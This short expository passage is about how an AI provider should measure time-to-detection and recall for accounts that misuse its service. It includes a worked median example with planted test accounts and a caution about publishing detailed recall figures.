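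Time to detection should run from the first harmful request, not from the first flag, or the figure will leave out the time before the system flagged anything. It also has to include the accounts that were never caught. Suppose testers plant ten accounts, and the provider catches six of them after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 8 days. The median for those six is 2.5 days. Counting the four misses as longer than 8 days raises the median to 6.5 days. A median that leaves out misses can even improve when the detector gets worse, because the slowest cases drop out.

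Publishing detailed recall figures could help attackers, since a low figure for one type of weapon would show them where detection is weakest. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing one range for all grave harms and giving the breakdown only to a regulator or independent auditor.
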